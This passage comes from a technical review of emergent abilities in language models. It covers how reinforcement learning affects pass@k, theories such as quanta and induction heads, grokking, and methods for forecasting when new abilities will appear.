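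Other experiments differ on how much the model must know beforehand. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning taught models to solve chains of three to five problems if they had already seen worked chains of two. Without those examples it brought no improvement, although the models could solve the individual problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports strong gains on separate mathematical skills, but these gains seldom carried over to problems requiring two skills together, and accuracy was near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), however, finds that models can learn to combine skills through reinforcement learning if they have first learned each skill well enough. The results probably differ because the tasks and the models' preparation differ, and none of these studies gives a general rule for predicting which combinations a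 model will learn.

### Gains and losses in the same model

Two studies from 2026 help explain why the overall curves were so hard to interpret. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed individual problems through training. The model became able to solve some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others, so pass@256 fell overall.

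Chance accounts for some of these apparent gains. A model that solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts has a 77% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and it could then succeed in the next 256 without having improved. A second experiment, by Chen and colleagues, is more convincing. They updated the model only on problems where all eight of its current attempts had failed, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on hard tests. Because there were no correct answers to reward, the training made the wrong answers less likely, which raised the probability of other answers.

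Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already close to 100%, so further training on the problem can only improve reliability. That training may also make the model's answers less varied, so that it can no longer solve some other problems. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that longer training eventually lets a model solve more problems, at least for the standard method on a fixed set of problems.

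Yang provides the most careful measurements, using 1,060 competition problems that did not overlap with the training data of one of the models and a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at large k, by about two points at k = 128, while two models with 7 billion parameters showed no clear loss. Each of the smaller models failed every attempt at 33 problems that the base model had solved at least once, and solved about a dozen that the base model had not. One of these two was the ProRL model, so even the best-known example of widening lost more problems than it gained here. This does not contradict its gains on puzzles, where the base model started from a much lower level.

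The losses were uneven across the hard problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. On problems like the second, which the trained models could no longer solve, they usually settled on one wrong answer. When Yang gave the ProRL model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution to each of nine such problems, it finished correctly in only 17% of attempts.

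Yang then trained five versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and compared them with the base model on 3,000 problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each. The four versions trained by reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and ended 10 to 17 problems behind, although only one of the four crossings passed the strict test. The fifth, trained on written solutions, led throughout and ended 24 problems ahead. As with distillation, this model had learned from solutions it had not produced itself.

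It is therefore well established that reinforcement learning makes models much more reliable, though in small models it often slightly reduces coverage. It can also add solutions that repeated attempts without it would not have found. These experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters and mostly short training runs. They cannot show how much of a frontier agent's ability comes from reinforcement learning, because frontier developers train on far more varied tasks and rarely release their base models.

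### Telling a new ability from a newly elicited one

Showing that a model already had an ability is easier than showing that training created it. One sound solution from the original model is enough if the tester has ruled out luck. To show that an ability is new, a tester has to rely on the original model's failures, which only set an upper limit on its success rate. After n failures in a row, the true rate is probably below about 3/n, which is 2.3% for 128 attempts and 0.07% for 4,096. A claim that training created an ability should therefore state how hard the tester tried to find it beforehand. Sun's puzzles are good evidence of a new ability because the original model failed thousands of times and the trained one almost always succeeded. Zhang's arithmetic is also good evidence because the researchers knew everything in the pre-training data.

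For most abilities of commercial agents, neither kind of evidence exists, and the answer depends on the effort allowed. Someone testing a model before release can instead ask what a user could get it to do with realistic amounts of prompting, sampling and further training. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 0.5% of attempts. A tester who tries 100 times has a 61% chance of seeing no success. A user who tries 1,000 times has a 99% chance of at least one success, and can use it if a program can identify which attempt worked.

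Whether training creates an ability or reveals it also determines which tests a developer has to repeat. If an ability is present but rare, withholding a later training stage gives little protection, because users may elicit the ability with a better prompt or, for an open-weight model, with cheap training of their own. If the ability depends on further training, an earlier test may have been accurate for the model it examined but is weak evidence about the next version. *Primitives and Paths* points out that two base models with similar scores can gain very different amounts from the same training. A developer can get some warning by testing the component skills of a dangerous task separately, even when the model has never completed the whole task.

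Average scores can hide both gains and losses on individual problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends also reporting which problems the base model could solve but the trained model cannot. Conversely, a safety tester could list the tasks that only the trained model can solve, then retry them on the base model with more attempts and better prompts.

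## Theories and internal mechanisms of abrupt learning

Experiments with prompts and further training show what a model can do, but not what changes inside it when it gains an ability. Any explanation has to account for why some abilities appear abruptly even though the average loss falls smoothly as models grow.

### Small jumps that add up to a smooth curve

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a model's knowledge comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta. A quantum might be a fact, or a simple skill such as continuing a sequence of numbers. They make three assumptions:

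1. A model either has a quantum or lacks it, and its performance depends on which ones it has.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and models learn the most useful ones first.
3. The usefulness of quanta follows a power law. The share of text that needs the k-th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

Suppose that learning a quantum lowers the loss on the text that needs it from b to a. A model with the first n quanta then has an average loss of about

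L(n) = a + c/n^α

where c is a constant. This is a smooth power law, although the model gains every quantum in a single step.

For example, let α = 1, b = 3 nats and a = 1 nat.

| Quanta learned | Average loss | Loss on text that needs quantum 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.116 | 3 |
| 20 | 1.059 | 3 |
| 40 | 1.030 | 1 |
| 80 | 1.015 | 1 |

Each time the number of learned quanta doubles, the gap between the average loss and 1 roughly halves. Learning quantum 30 lowers the loss by 2 nats on the text that needs it, but that is less than 0.1% of all the text. The average loss therefore falls by only 0.0014, which is too little to notice on a chart.

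To connect quanta with scale, Michaud and colleagues assume that each quantum takes up the same number of parameters and that a model needs a fixed number of examples to learn it. In the table's example, predicting text requires quantum 20 a quarter as often as quantum 10. A model would therefore need twice as many parameters but four times as much data to learn quantum 20. A benchmark score will jump if the quanta it depends on are learned close together, and rise gradually if they are spread out. This would explain why some BIG-bench tasks had high breakthroughness and others high linearity.

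The researchers first tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 subtasks. Each input indicated one subtask and included a string of 100 bits, and the network had to work out whether three particular bits contained an odd number of ones. The first subtask appeared about 630 times as often as the hundredth. In networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss followed a power law. This shows the mechanism can work, but the researchers had built the separate skills into the data.

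Michaud and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary text, using Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters. The loss on some tokens fell sharply at one model size, but on most tokens it fell over several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several quanta. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to refute from scaling curves, because a sharp curve counts as one quantum and a gradual curve as many. They had only one training run per model size and acknowledge that some of the sharp drops could be noise.

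A more independent test used the smallest Pythia model. The researchers took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted well, grouped those for which training would adjust its parameters in similar ways, and treated each group as a rough stand-in for a quantum. The Pythia models' scaling exponent of 0.083 implies that a group's size should be proportional to its rank raised to the power −1.08. The measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. This is only weak support, since −1.24 would imply a scaling exponent of 0.24, about three times the actual one.

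Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives a power-law distribution of subtasks from a model of the data, but suggests that networks learn the subtasks gradually and in parallel. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how loss falls with parameters, but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. The theory therefore shows that loss can fall smoothly even if skills are learned abruptly, but not that most skills are learned abruptly. The experiments on invented biographies are better evidence for one part of the theory, because models in those experiments did need to be larger to learn rarer facts.

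### Why combinations of skills may improve together

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, ask why a tiny drop in loss can greatly change what a model can do. Most of the loss is the unavoidable uncertainty of text, the E in Hoffmann's formula, so they consider only the excess above it. Their example, from Terry Winograd, is "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A person knows that "they" means the councilmen, but a model that gives both readings equal probability has an excess loss of 0.69 nats on that question. Ten times more parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, so such mistakes must become rarer.

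In their theory, understanding a passage takes several skills, which occur together at random. Competence at a skill is the model's success rate on passages that need it, so a model can be partly competent. Their main result is that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 10% of passages. After a tenfold increase in scale, it makes mistakes on 5%.
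2. Join the passages in twos. At most 10% of the joined passages contain a mistake, the same share as before the increase.
3. A joined passage needs twice as many skills, which can be regarded as the original number of pairs.
4. The calculation that guaranteed a level of competence at single skills before the increase therefore guarantees the same level for pairs after it.

Another tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four skills, and a third tenfold increase extends it to groups of eight. With 10,000 skills there are 10³² possible groups of eight, far more than a training set of 10¹³ tokens could contain. A model that can handle most of them must be combining skills in ways that did not appear in its training data.

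On this account, many abilities improve together, but none has to improve abruptly, and Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence". Their guarantee depends on strong assumptions, especially that text mixes skills at random. It is also an average over text like the training data, so it does not predict when a model will learn any particular combination of skills. In the *OMEGA* experiments, training on separate mathematical skills seldom helped with problems that needed two together. This does not contradict the theory, because specially designed problems are not a random sample of text, but it shows that the average is a poor guide to performance on a difficult case.

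A related theory does predict jumps in ability. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) assumes that models build advanced skills from simpler ones and succeed at a task only if a chain of links connects every pair of skills the task requires. As links accumulate in a random network, large connected clusters can form suddenly, and abilities appear with them. The earlier theory predicts a different curve partly because it gives partial credit for competence instead of requiring every connection to be in place.

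### Induction heads

These theories do not specify what a skill looks like inside a network. One of the best-studied examples of a skill's internal mechanism is the induction head. Transformers contain attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". The induction head works with a head in an earlier layer, which adds a record of the previous token to each token.

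*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) examined 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters at many points in training. It measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed constant. Induction heads formed in the same period. The models became better at predicting repeated phrases, but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" when "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs" in the text.

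The evidence that induction heads caused the change is strong for small models. One-layer models, which cannot link two heads in different layers, went through the change only when their architecture was altered so that a single layer was enough to form induction heads. Removing the induction heads from small trained models greatly reduced in-context learning.

The evidence for the largest models is only correlational, because the Anthropic team did not remove heads from them. The team also saved only about 15 copies of each model during training, each after about twice as much training as the last. The whole transition fits into about one interval between copies, so the data cannot show how abrupt it was. The correlation could also arise if models learned at this point to combine layers in general, which would produce induction heads and other mechanisms together.

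All-or-nothing scoring cannot have caused this jump, because the measure is a difference in loss. But the jump occurred at a certain point in training, not at a certain model size. The difference was about 0.4 nats in both tiny models and the 13-billion-parameter model. The formation of induction heads therefore cannot by itself explain why some few-shot tasks worked only in the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models. In larger models, the same kind of head may perform more abstract functions. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that helped with translation, and one that could match a new pair, such as a month and an animal, to earlier pairs of the same type.

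Later studies examined the transition more closely in very small networks. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024), a two-layer transformer first learned to choose at random between the two labels in its prompt. Its loss then fell suddenly to almost zero as induction heads formed, and accuracy reached 99.99%. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, found that only three dimensions of the parameter space account for the change in a simplified transformer. In this model, the time before the sudden change grows with the square of the text length.

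### Grokking and progress measures

In 2022, OpenAI researchers reported that small networks sometimes memorise their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly succeed, a pattern they called grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside a one-layer transformer that groks addition modulo 113, where numbers start again from zero at 113, so 100 + 50 = 37. The researchers trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training example right, but test accuracy stayed low until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data), when it rose to nearly 100%.

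The trained network treats numbers as positions on a circle and adds them by rotation. To add a and b, it gives each possible answer c a score of approximately

score(c) = Σ w_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where the w_k are fixed weights. At the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. With equal weights of 1, the answer 37 to 100 + 50 would score 5, while 38 would score about −2. Nanda and colleagues found that this formula explains 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

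Once the researchers knew the method, they tracked how it formed by computing two measures from saved copies of the network. *Restricted loss* is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it shows how well the unfinished method works alone. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when those frequencies are removed from the output, and it shows how much the network still relies on memorised answers.

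| Epochs | Phase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Memorisation | Training loss and excluded loss fell; test loss and restricted loss stayed high |
| 1,400–9,400 | Circuit formation | Restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose; training and test loss stayed flat |
| 9,400–14,000 | Cleanup | Test loss dropped suddenly as the network lost its memorised answers |

The leap in test accuracy therefore came after the network had built the general method. During training, a procedure called weight decay kept shrinking the parameters, which favoured the general method because it needs smaller parameters than memorisation does. This complicates the argument about metrics, because test loss is a graded measure of behaviour, yet it stayed flat and then fell suddenly. Only a measure based on the network's internal method showed the gradual progress.

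According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the idea that memorising and general methods compete led to predictions of two further effects, which experiments then confirmed. In one, "ungrokking", a network loses its general method when it continues training on too little data. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) notes that grokking is not limited to transformers. But Nanda's networks grokked only with weight decay or a similar constraint, and with enough training data, training and test loss fell together, still sharply. Language models are usually trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so a long period of pure memorisation is less likely in pre-training.

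Progress measures are also seriously limited as a warning system, because researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to copies of the model saved earlier in training. Nanda and colleagues could not have computed restricted loss without knowing the five frequencies, and they could not predict when the abrupt improvement would come.

### Evidence from larger models

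*Understanding AI from the Inside*, written in November 2026, still describes grokking as the setting where researchers have demonstrated progress measures most completely. Larger models show some evidence of similar changes. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025) describes how Li and colleagues reported grokking in large-scale pre-training. They found that models began to generalise at different times in different domains, often well after the training loss had levelled off. The paths that examples took through the network also became more structured, and different examples shared more of the same paths. This resembles the move from memorising to a general method, but the evidence is less complete than Nanda's because it doesn't include a formula that reproduces the model's answers.

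Such formulas may not exist for many abilities. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) quote an Anthropic study of a larger language model, which found that even simple responses seemed to require "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" to describe faithfully. They cite this roundabout processing when they argue that nobody has yet shown that language models, however capable, are intelligent.

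### Emergence as a simpler description

Krakauer and colleagues call a property emergent when a system's organisation allows a new and much simpler description that still predicts its behaviour. Fluid dynamics, for example, describes water by quantities such as pressure and total mass, without following each molecule. An abrupt gain is not enough, because a computer program may work only once its last line is in place, but nobody would call the result emergent.

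Some researchers distinguish systems such as water, where complex behaviour comes from simple parts, from systems such as brains and language models, which absorb much of their structure from a complex environment. A language model might do well on a test because training has, in effect, programmed the necessary details into it one by one. Researchers can't distinguish this from a compact general method using an accuracy curve, so they have to look inside the network.

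Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say the term typically applies when at least some of them hold. Nanda's network is a good test because researchers know how it works.

| Condition | What it means | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding more components produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Not shown: the network stayed the same size |
| Criticality | A rapid change brings a new organisation with a new description | Partly: test accuracy leapt, but the organisation formed gradually |
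| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more efficiently | Met: the five frequencies are enough, and performance improves without the rest |
| Novel bases | The system finds a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Met: it encodes numbers as sines and cosines |
| Generalization | Abilities from one task help with different tasks | Not shown: it solves new sums, but only of the same kind |

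By this standard, the network's ability is emergent because its method is compact, and it would still be emergent if test accuracy had risen slowly. The curve for GPT-3's three-digit addition is more famous, but nobody can say whether that ability meets the conditions for compression and novel bases, because there is no comparable account of its mechanism.

Krakauer and colleagues discuss a less certain case, a transformer called OthelloGPT that learned only from lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Another study argued that this representation was really a large "bag of heuristics", and Krakauer and colleagues see only weak evidence that the network used it to choose moves. The case is also hard to judge by their standard, which doesn't specify how compressed a representation must be or how many conditions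 are enough.

They also separate emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they define as solving many problems with a few compact and reusable ideas. In their view, language models have at best shown emergent capability. Recent AI solutions to open mathematical problems don't settle this, because the claim is about whether a system relies on a few such ideas, not how hard the problems are.

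### Nonlinear dynamics and the case for studying behaviour

Havlík takes almost the opposite view, that all abilities of deep neural networks are emergent, whether or not they appear suddenly. In his account, they arise from the cooperation of many simple units in a nonlinear system, and nobody can derive them from the behaviour of single neurons. The only way to find out what a network will learn is to train it. To show how sensitive such systems are, he cites an experiment where changing one starting parameter by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all of them afresh.

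This sensitivity fits Zhao's finding that models with different random seeds can end up with very different abilities. Developers can still forecast the average loss of a large run very accurately. Nanda's work is also a counterexample to the strongest form of Havlík's claim, because it explains an ability of a whole network through its parameters and neurons. Havlík may still be right in practice about large models. But his definition doesn't help much in the debate about scale, because it applies equally to an ability that improves steadily and one that jumps. Shu, Jia and colleagues (2026) move even further from that debate in *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models*, where they define emergence through a model's performance as data, size and training steps all approach infinity.

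People who have to prepare for new abilities can reply that the definition of "emergence" hardly matters, and that forecasters should leave it to others and study what models do. A model that can find security flaws is equally dangerous whether it uses one elegant method or thousands of separate tricks. Olsson and colleagues make the related safety point that sudden changes in behaviour between one scale and the next make it harder for researchers and society to prepare.

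Mechanisms are still relevant, although the reply is right about the word. A compact method is more likely than a collection of tricks to work on unfamiliar problems, so knowing the mechanism can help testers judge how far an ability extends. An ability can also develop without any visible change in behaviour. For about 8,000 epochs, Nanda's network was building a general method for addition while its test loss did not improve.

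## Attempts to predict new abilities before they appear

Hidden progress like that in Nanda's network can serve as a warning only if someone can measure it before the ability appears. Wei and colleagues argued in 2022 that nobody could have foreseen emergent abilities just by extending a curve drawn through small models' scores. Their claim concerns only that method, and researchers have since tried several others. Berti and colleagues report that earlier studies had found no clear trend in which types of task are most emergent, so researchers could not rely on subject matter alone.

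A forecast tests the claim fully if the smaller models still fail the task, the forecaster commits to a prediction before the larger model exists, and the larger model then succeeds.

### The GPT-4 forecast

OpenAI made the best-known early attempt while it was training GPT-4. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe how OpenAI fitted a power law to the results of smaller models, which had used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The formula was

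−(average of ln(pass rate)) = a / C^k

where C is training compute, a and k are fitted constants, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that pass all the tests. Because of the logarithm, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress at very low pass rates becomes visible.

The method needs problems that small models solve at least occasionally, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were close for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest one. OpenAI registered them before training finished, which makes them much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. But the forecasts were about improvement in an ability that smaller models already had to some degree, and a wholly new ability would have shown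 up among the 15 excluded problems.

OpenAI also described tasks on which simple power laws did not predict results, according to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*. The tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of them, hindsight neglect, the model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of its outcome. For example, a man takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and he wins. The bet was still a mistake, because on average it loses $85. OpenAI's earlier models had become worse at such questions as they grew, so extending that trend would have meant predicting a worse score for GPT-4, but GPT-4 got nearly all of them right.

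### Finding signs of an ability in models that fail

With enough attempts, a tester can measure a success rate so low that an ordinary test would record it as zero. In 2024, Shengding Hu and colleagues introduced PassUntil, in which a model keeps attempting a problem until it succeeds a set number of times. If it takes K attempts to get r successes, the estimated success rate is r/K. Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, they predicted its code generation score, and the actual score differed from the prediction by only 0.05%.

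Hu and colleagues also found a task on which improvement accelerated in a way the standard formula could not fit. So even with an accurate measurement of a tiny success rate, a forecaster still has to know what shape the curve will take.

The lower a model's success rate, the more attempts it takes to observe a success, and on dangerous tasks the cost can be prohibitive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a frontier model. At a success rate of one in 1,000, the first success would cost about $3–5 million.

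In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues fine-tuned small models on a task and found that the jump in performance came at a smaller model size, and that more training examples lowered that size further. Suppose models start to beat chance at 3 billion parameters after fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, and at 1 billion after 10,000. A forecaster can extend this trend towards zero examples to estimate the size at which models will start to succeed from a prompt alone.

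"Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning" tested its method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, where larger open models had already shown a jump in performance. In some cases, the method could predict whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability. That range would have been too short to predict the most famous early example, because the largest GPT-3 model used about 13 times as much compute as the next largest.

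### Fitting curves across released models

Few researchers can train their own family of models, so some have used the scores of models that others have released. This is difficult because developers differ in how much ability they get from the same compute. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto first summarised each model's benchmark scores as a few general capabilities, which rose steadily with the logarithm of compute within each model family. They then fitted an S-shaped curve relating these capabilities to the score on a particular task.

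For example, suppose models score 50% on a task once their general capability reaches 1. If one family reaches that level at 10²³ FLOP and a less efficient one at 3 × 10²³, the two families have different compute thresholds, but the same curve relates capability to score in both. Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed such smooth curves, and that weaker models' results could predict those of stronger ones. But the second step, from capability to score, requires some models that have begun to do the task, as does the Marin Community team's method.

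Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis, which found no sharp size thresholds, also pooled released models, drawing on two sets from public leaderboards, one of 1,186 models and the other of 4,569. Sun, Wang and Søgaard had reached a similar view in *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (2024), which applied standard statistical tests to model scores and questioned common assumptions about emergent abilities.

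Pooling results across model families can hide sudden jumps in ability. If ten families each jump from 5% to 90%, but at ten different sizes, each jump raises the pooled average by only 8.5 points. There is also less independent evidence than the number of models suggests. According to Kearns, the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard listed 4,576 models but only 64 architectures. Many of the models are fine-tuned versions of the same base models, so they share a pre-training run.

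*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which also uses leaderboard data, excludes reasoning models because the data do not include the compute these models use while answering. It also has little information on large proprietary models. A smooth curve through the remaining models is therefore weak evidence of how the next frontier agent will perform.

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score that 98% of post-trained models should fall below at each amount of pre-training compute, rather than the average score. Developers can use this boundary to estimate roughly how good a model could become with current post-training methods. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the boundary is 83% on an instruction-following test and 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

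To test how long such a boundary holds, the researchers fitted it to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On the mathematics problems, the boundary kept rising. Accounting for compute helped less than one might expect, reducing the average error from 3.6 points with a fixed score as the boundary to 2.2 points.

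These tests also covered only the range of compute that earlier models had reached, so they show that a boundary can stay accurate for a few months but don't show whether it can predict what a larger model will do. If developers discover a much better training method, more models than expected will score above the boundary, but the researchers will see this only after those models are released.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

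In 2024, Schaeffer and a new group of co-authors examined why scores remained hard to predict, a question his work on metrics had left open. They studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. The loss on the correct option followed scale closely, but the relationship weakened with each step in converting that loss into a score.

The main cause was the wrong options. Because multiple-choice grade compares the options, a forecaster has to predict the wrong options' probabilities too. Suppose a question has two options, and a small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.03. The rest goes to tokens that are not among the options. A scaling law correctly predicts that a larger model will give the correct option a probability of 0.06. Its grade still depends on the other option:

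| Model | Correct option | Wrong option | Loss on correct option | Correct option's share of the two | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.02 | 0.03 | 3.91 | 40% | 0 |
| Large, case 1 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 2.81 | 60% | 1 |
| Large, case 2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 2.81 | 37.5% | 0 |

In the second case, the model has learned that both options are plausible, perhaps because both fit the topic, but not which one is true. Forecasters can't distinguish the two cases from the loss on the correct answer, even if they predict that loss perfectly. The problem disappears once the correct option's probability exceeds 0.5, because no other option can then be more likely. It is therefore worst for weak models, whose results forecasters most need to interpret. Schaeffer and his co-authors suggested that scaling laws for the wrong options might be possible but did not provide a working forecast.

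Wu and Lo, in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, found another way in which an average score can hide information. They sorted the questions in each benchmark by difficulty. As models grew, performance on the hard questions first fell and then rose, while performance on the easy ones rose, fell and then rose steadily. The two trends could cancel out, as in this invented example with equal numbers of easy and hard questions:

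| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 32% | 18% | 25% |
| Second | 38% | 12% | 25% |
| Third | 34% | 16% | 25% |
| Largest | 50% | 26% | 38% |

Average scores can hide changes in performance that come before a jump. In Wu and Lo's data, the easy questions began their lasting improvement at roughly the same point as the overall score jumped. Wu and Lo therefore fitted separate curves to the easy and hard questions, using only models from before the jump, and combined them to predict when the jump would come and how high the score would go. This directly addresses the claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable, but they tested the method on jumps that had already happened. The trends before a jump are also subtle, so a forecaster who doesn't know that one is coming could mistake them for noise.

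### Direct forecasts and substitute measures

Krajewski and colleagues, working at Apple, fitted task scores directly to training compute. Many earlier forecasts had first predicted a loss and then converted it into a score. Krajewski's team used

−ln Q = A / C^α

where Q is accuracy, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, and A and α are fitted separately for each benchmark. This gives an S-shaped curve of the same kind as in Schaeffer's argument about metrics. If α is 0.3, for example, a score of 10% becomes 32% with ten times more compute and 56% with a hundred times more.

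Krajewski and colleagues ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They used runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP to fit a formula that predicts benchmark scores directly from training compute, then predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the GSM8K math problems. In a separate comparison, the direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 to 4.7 points for methods that first predict the model's loss and then convert it into a score. The researchers explain that errors in the predicted loss grow during this conversion.

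These results look much better than those of Lourie's earlier re-examination, in which 39% of tasks scaled predictably. This is probably partly because Krajewski's team trained every model by one method. They also fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore predict how quickly an ability will improve once scores rise above chance, but not when that rise will begin. When the team switched to training on general web text, the models stayed at chance on mathematics and code, so there were no usable scores for fitting the formula.

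A substitute measure can sometimes provide information before an ability appears. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, had models read expert solutions instead of writing their own. At each token, they recorded measures such as the model's uncertainty and how highly it ranked the expert's next token. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the crucial steps once it has seen the steps before them.

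On six hard reasoning benchmarks, rankings of 18 models based on a combination of these figures had an average correlation of 0.81 with the models' true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on loss on ordinary web text. Patel and colleagues also used their measures to predict accuracy later in a training run, across an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of other methods. Ranking is easier than forecasting, because one can know which of two models is better without knowing whether either will reach a useful level.

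*SuperValid* (Sun, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measured loss on new test material. Language models extracted the concepts behind benchmark questions, retrieved related passages and rewrote them. Loss on this material matched scores in six domains with a typical error of about four percentage points, even across models trained on different data. This helps compare models when ordinary loss is misleading, as it was in the Basque experiments. But the fit is mostly to existing models, and forecasting a larger model's scores would still require predicting its loss on the new material.

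Forecasts of loss also have limits. Lourie and colleagues successfully extrapolated the scaling law from their small, well-tuned models to one with 268 million parameters, which takes about 60 times as much compute to train as the largest of them. When they extrapolated much further, independent estimates from different samples of runs diverged, mainly because the fitted value of the lowest possible loss (E in Hoffmann's formula) varied widely between samples.

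The assumptions behind an extrapolation can reverse its conclusion. Lourie and colleagues compared two network designs that differ in where they place normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. When they assumed that both designs had the same lowest possible loss, one design stayed ahead at every scale. When they let the two values differ, they predicted that the other design would overtake it at sizes larger than those they had tested. Both assumptions extrapolated about equally well to the largest models they had trained.

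### Hinted scaling laws

The most promising recent method makes a test easier by a controlled amount. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem and colleagues give a model part of the solution and measure how its score rises as they reveal more. They use three kinds of hint:

- *Truncation* shows the first part of a worked solution.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with some of its words hidden at random.
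- *Logit mixing* lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence the choice of each token. The software adds H times the teacher's score for each possible token to the model's own score, so a larger H gives the teacher more influence.

With no hints, the Delphi models score near zero on GSM8K until about 10²² FLOP. When masking reveals half the words, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scores above 7%. Small models that all score near zero without hints therefore differ in how well they can use them.

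Apart from a floor and a ceiling, the fitted formula is

accuracy = σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is training compute, H is the amount of help and σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory. Comparing models with the same amount of help gives β₁, and giving one model different amounts of help gives β₂. The ratio between them is an exchange rate between help and compute.

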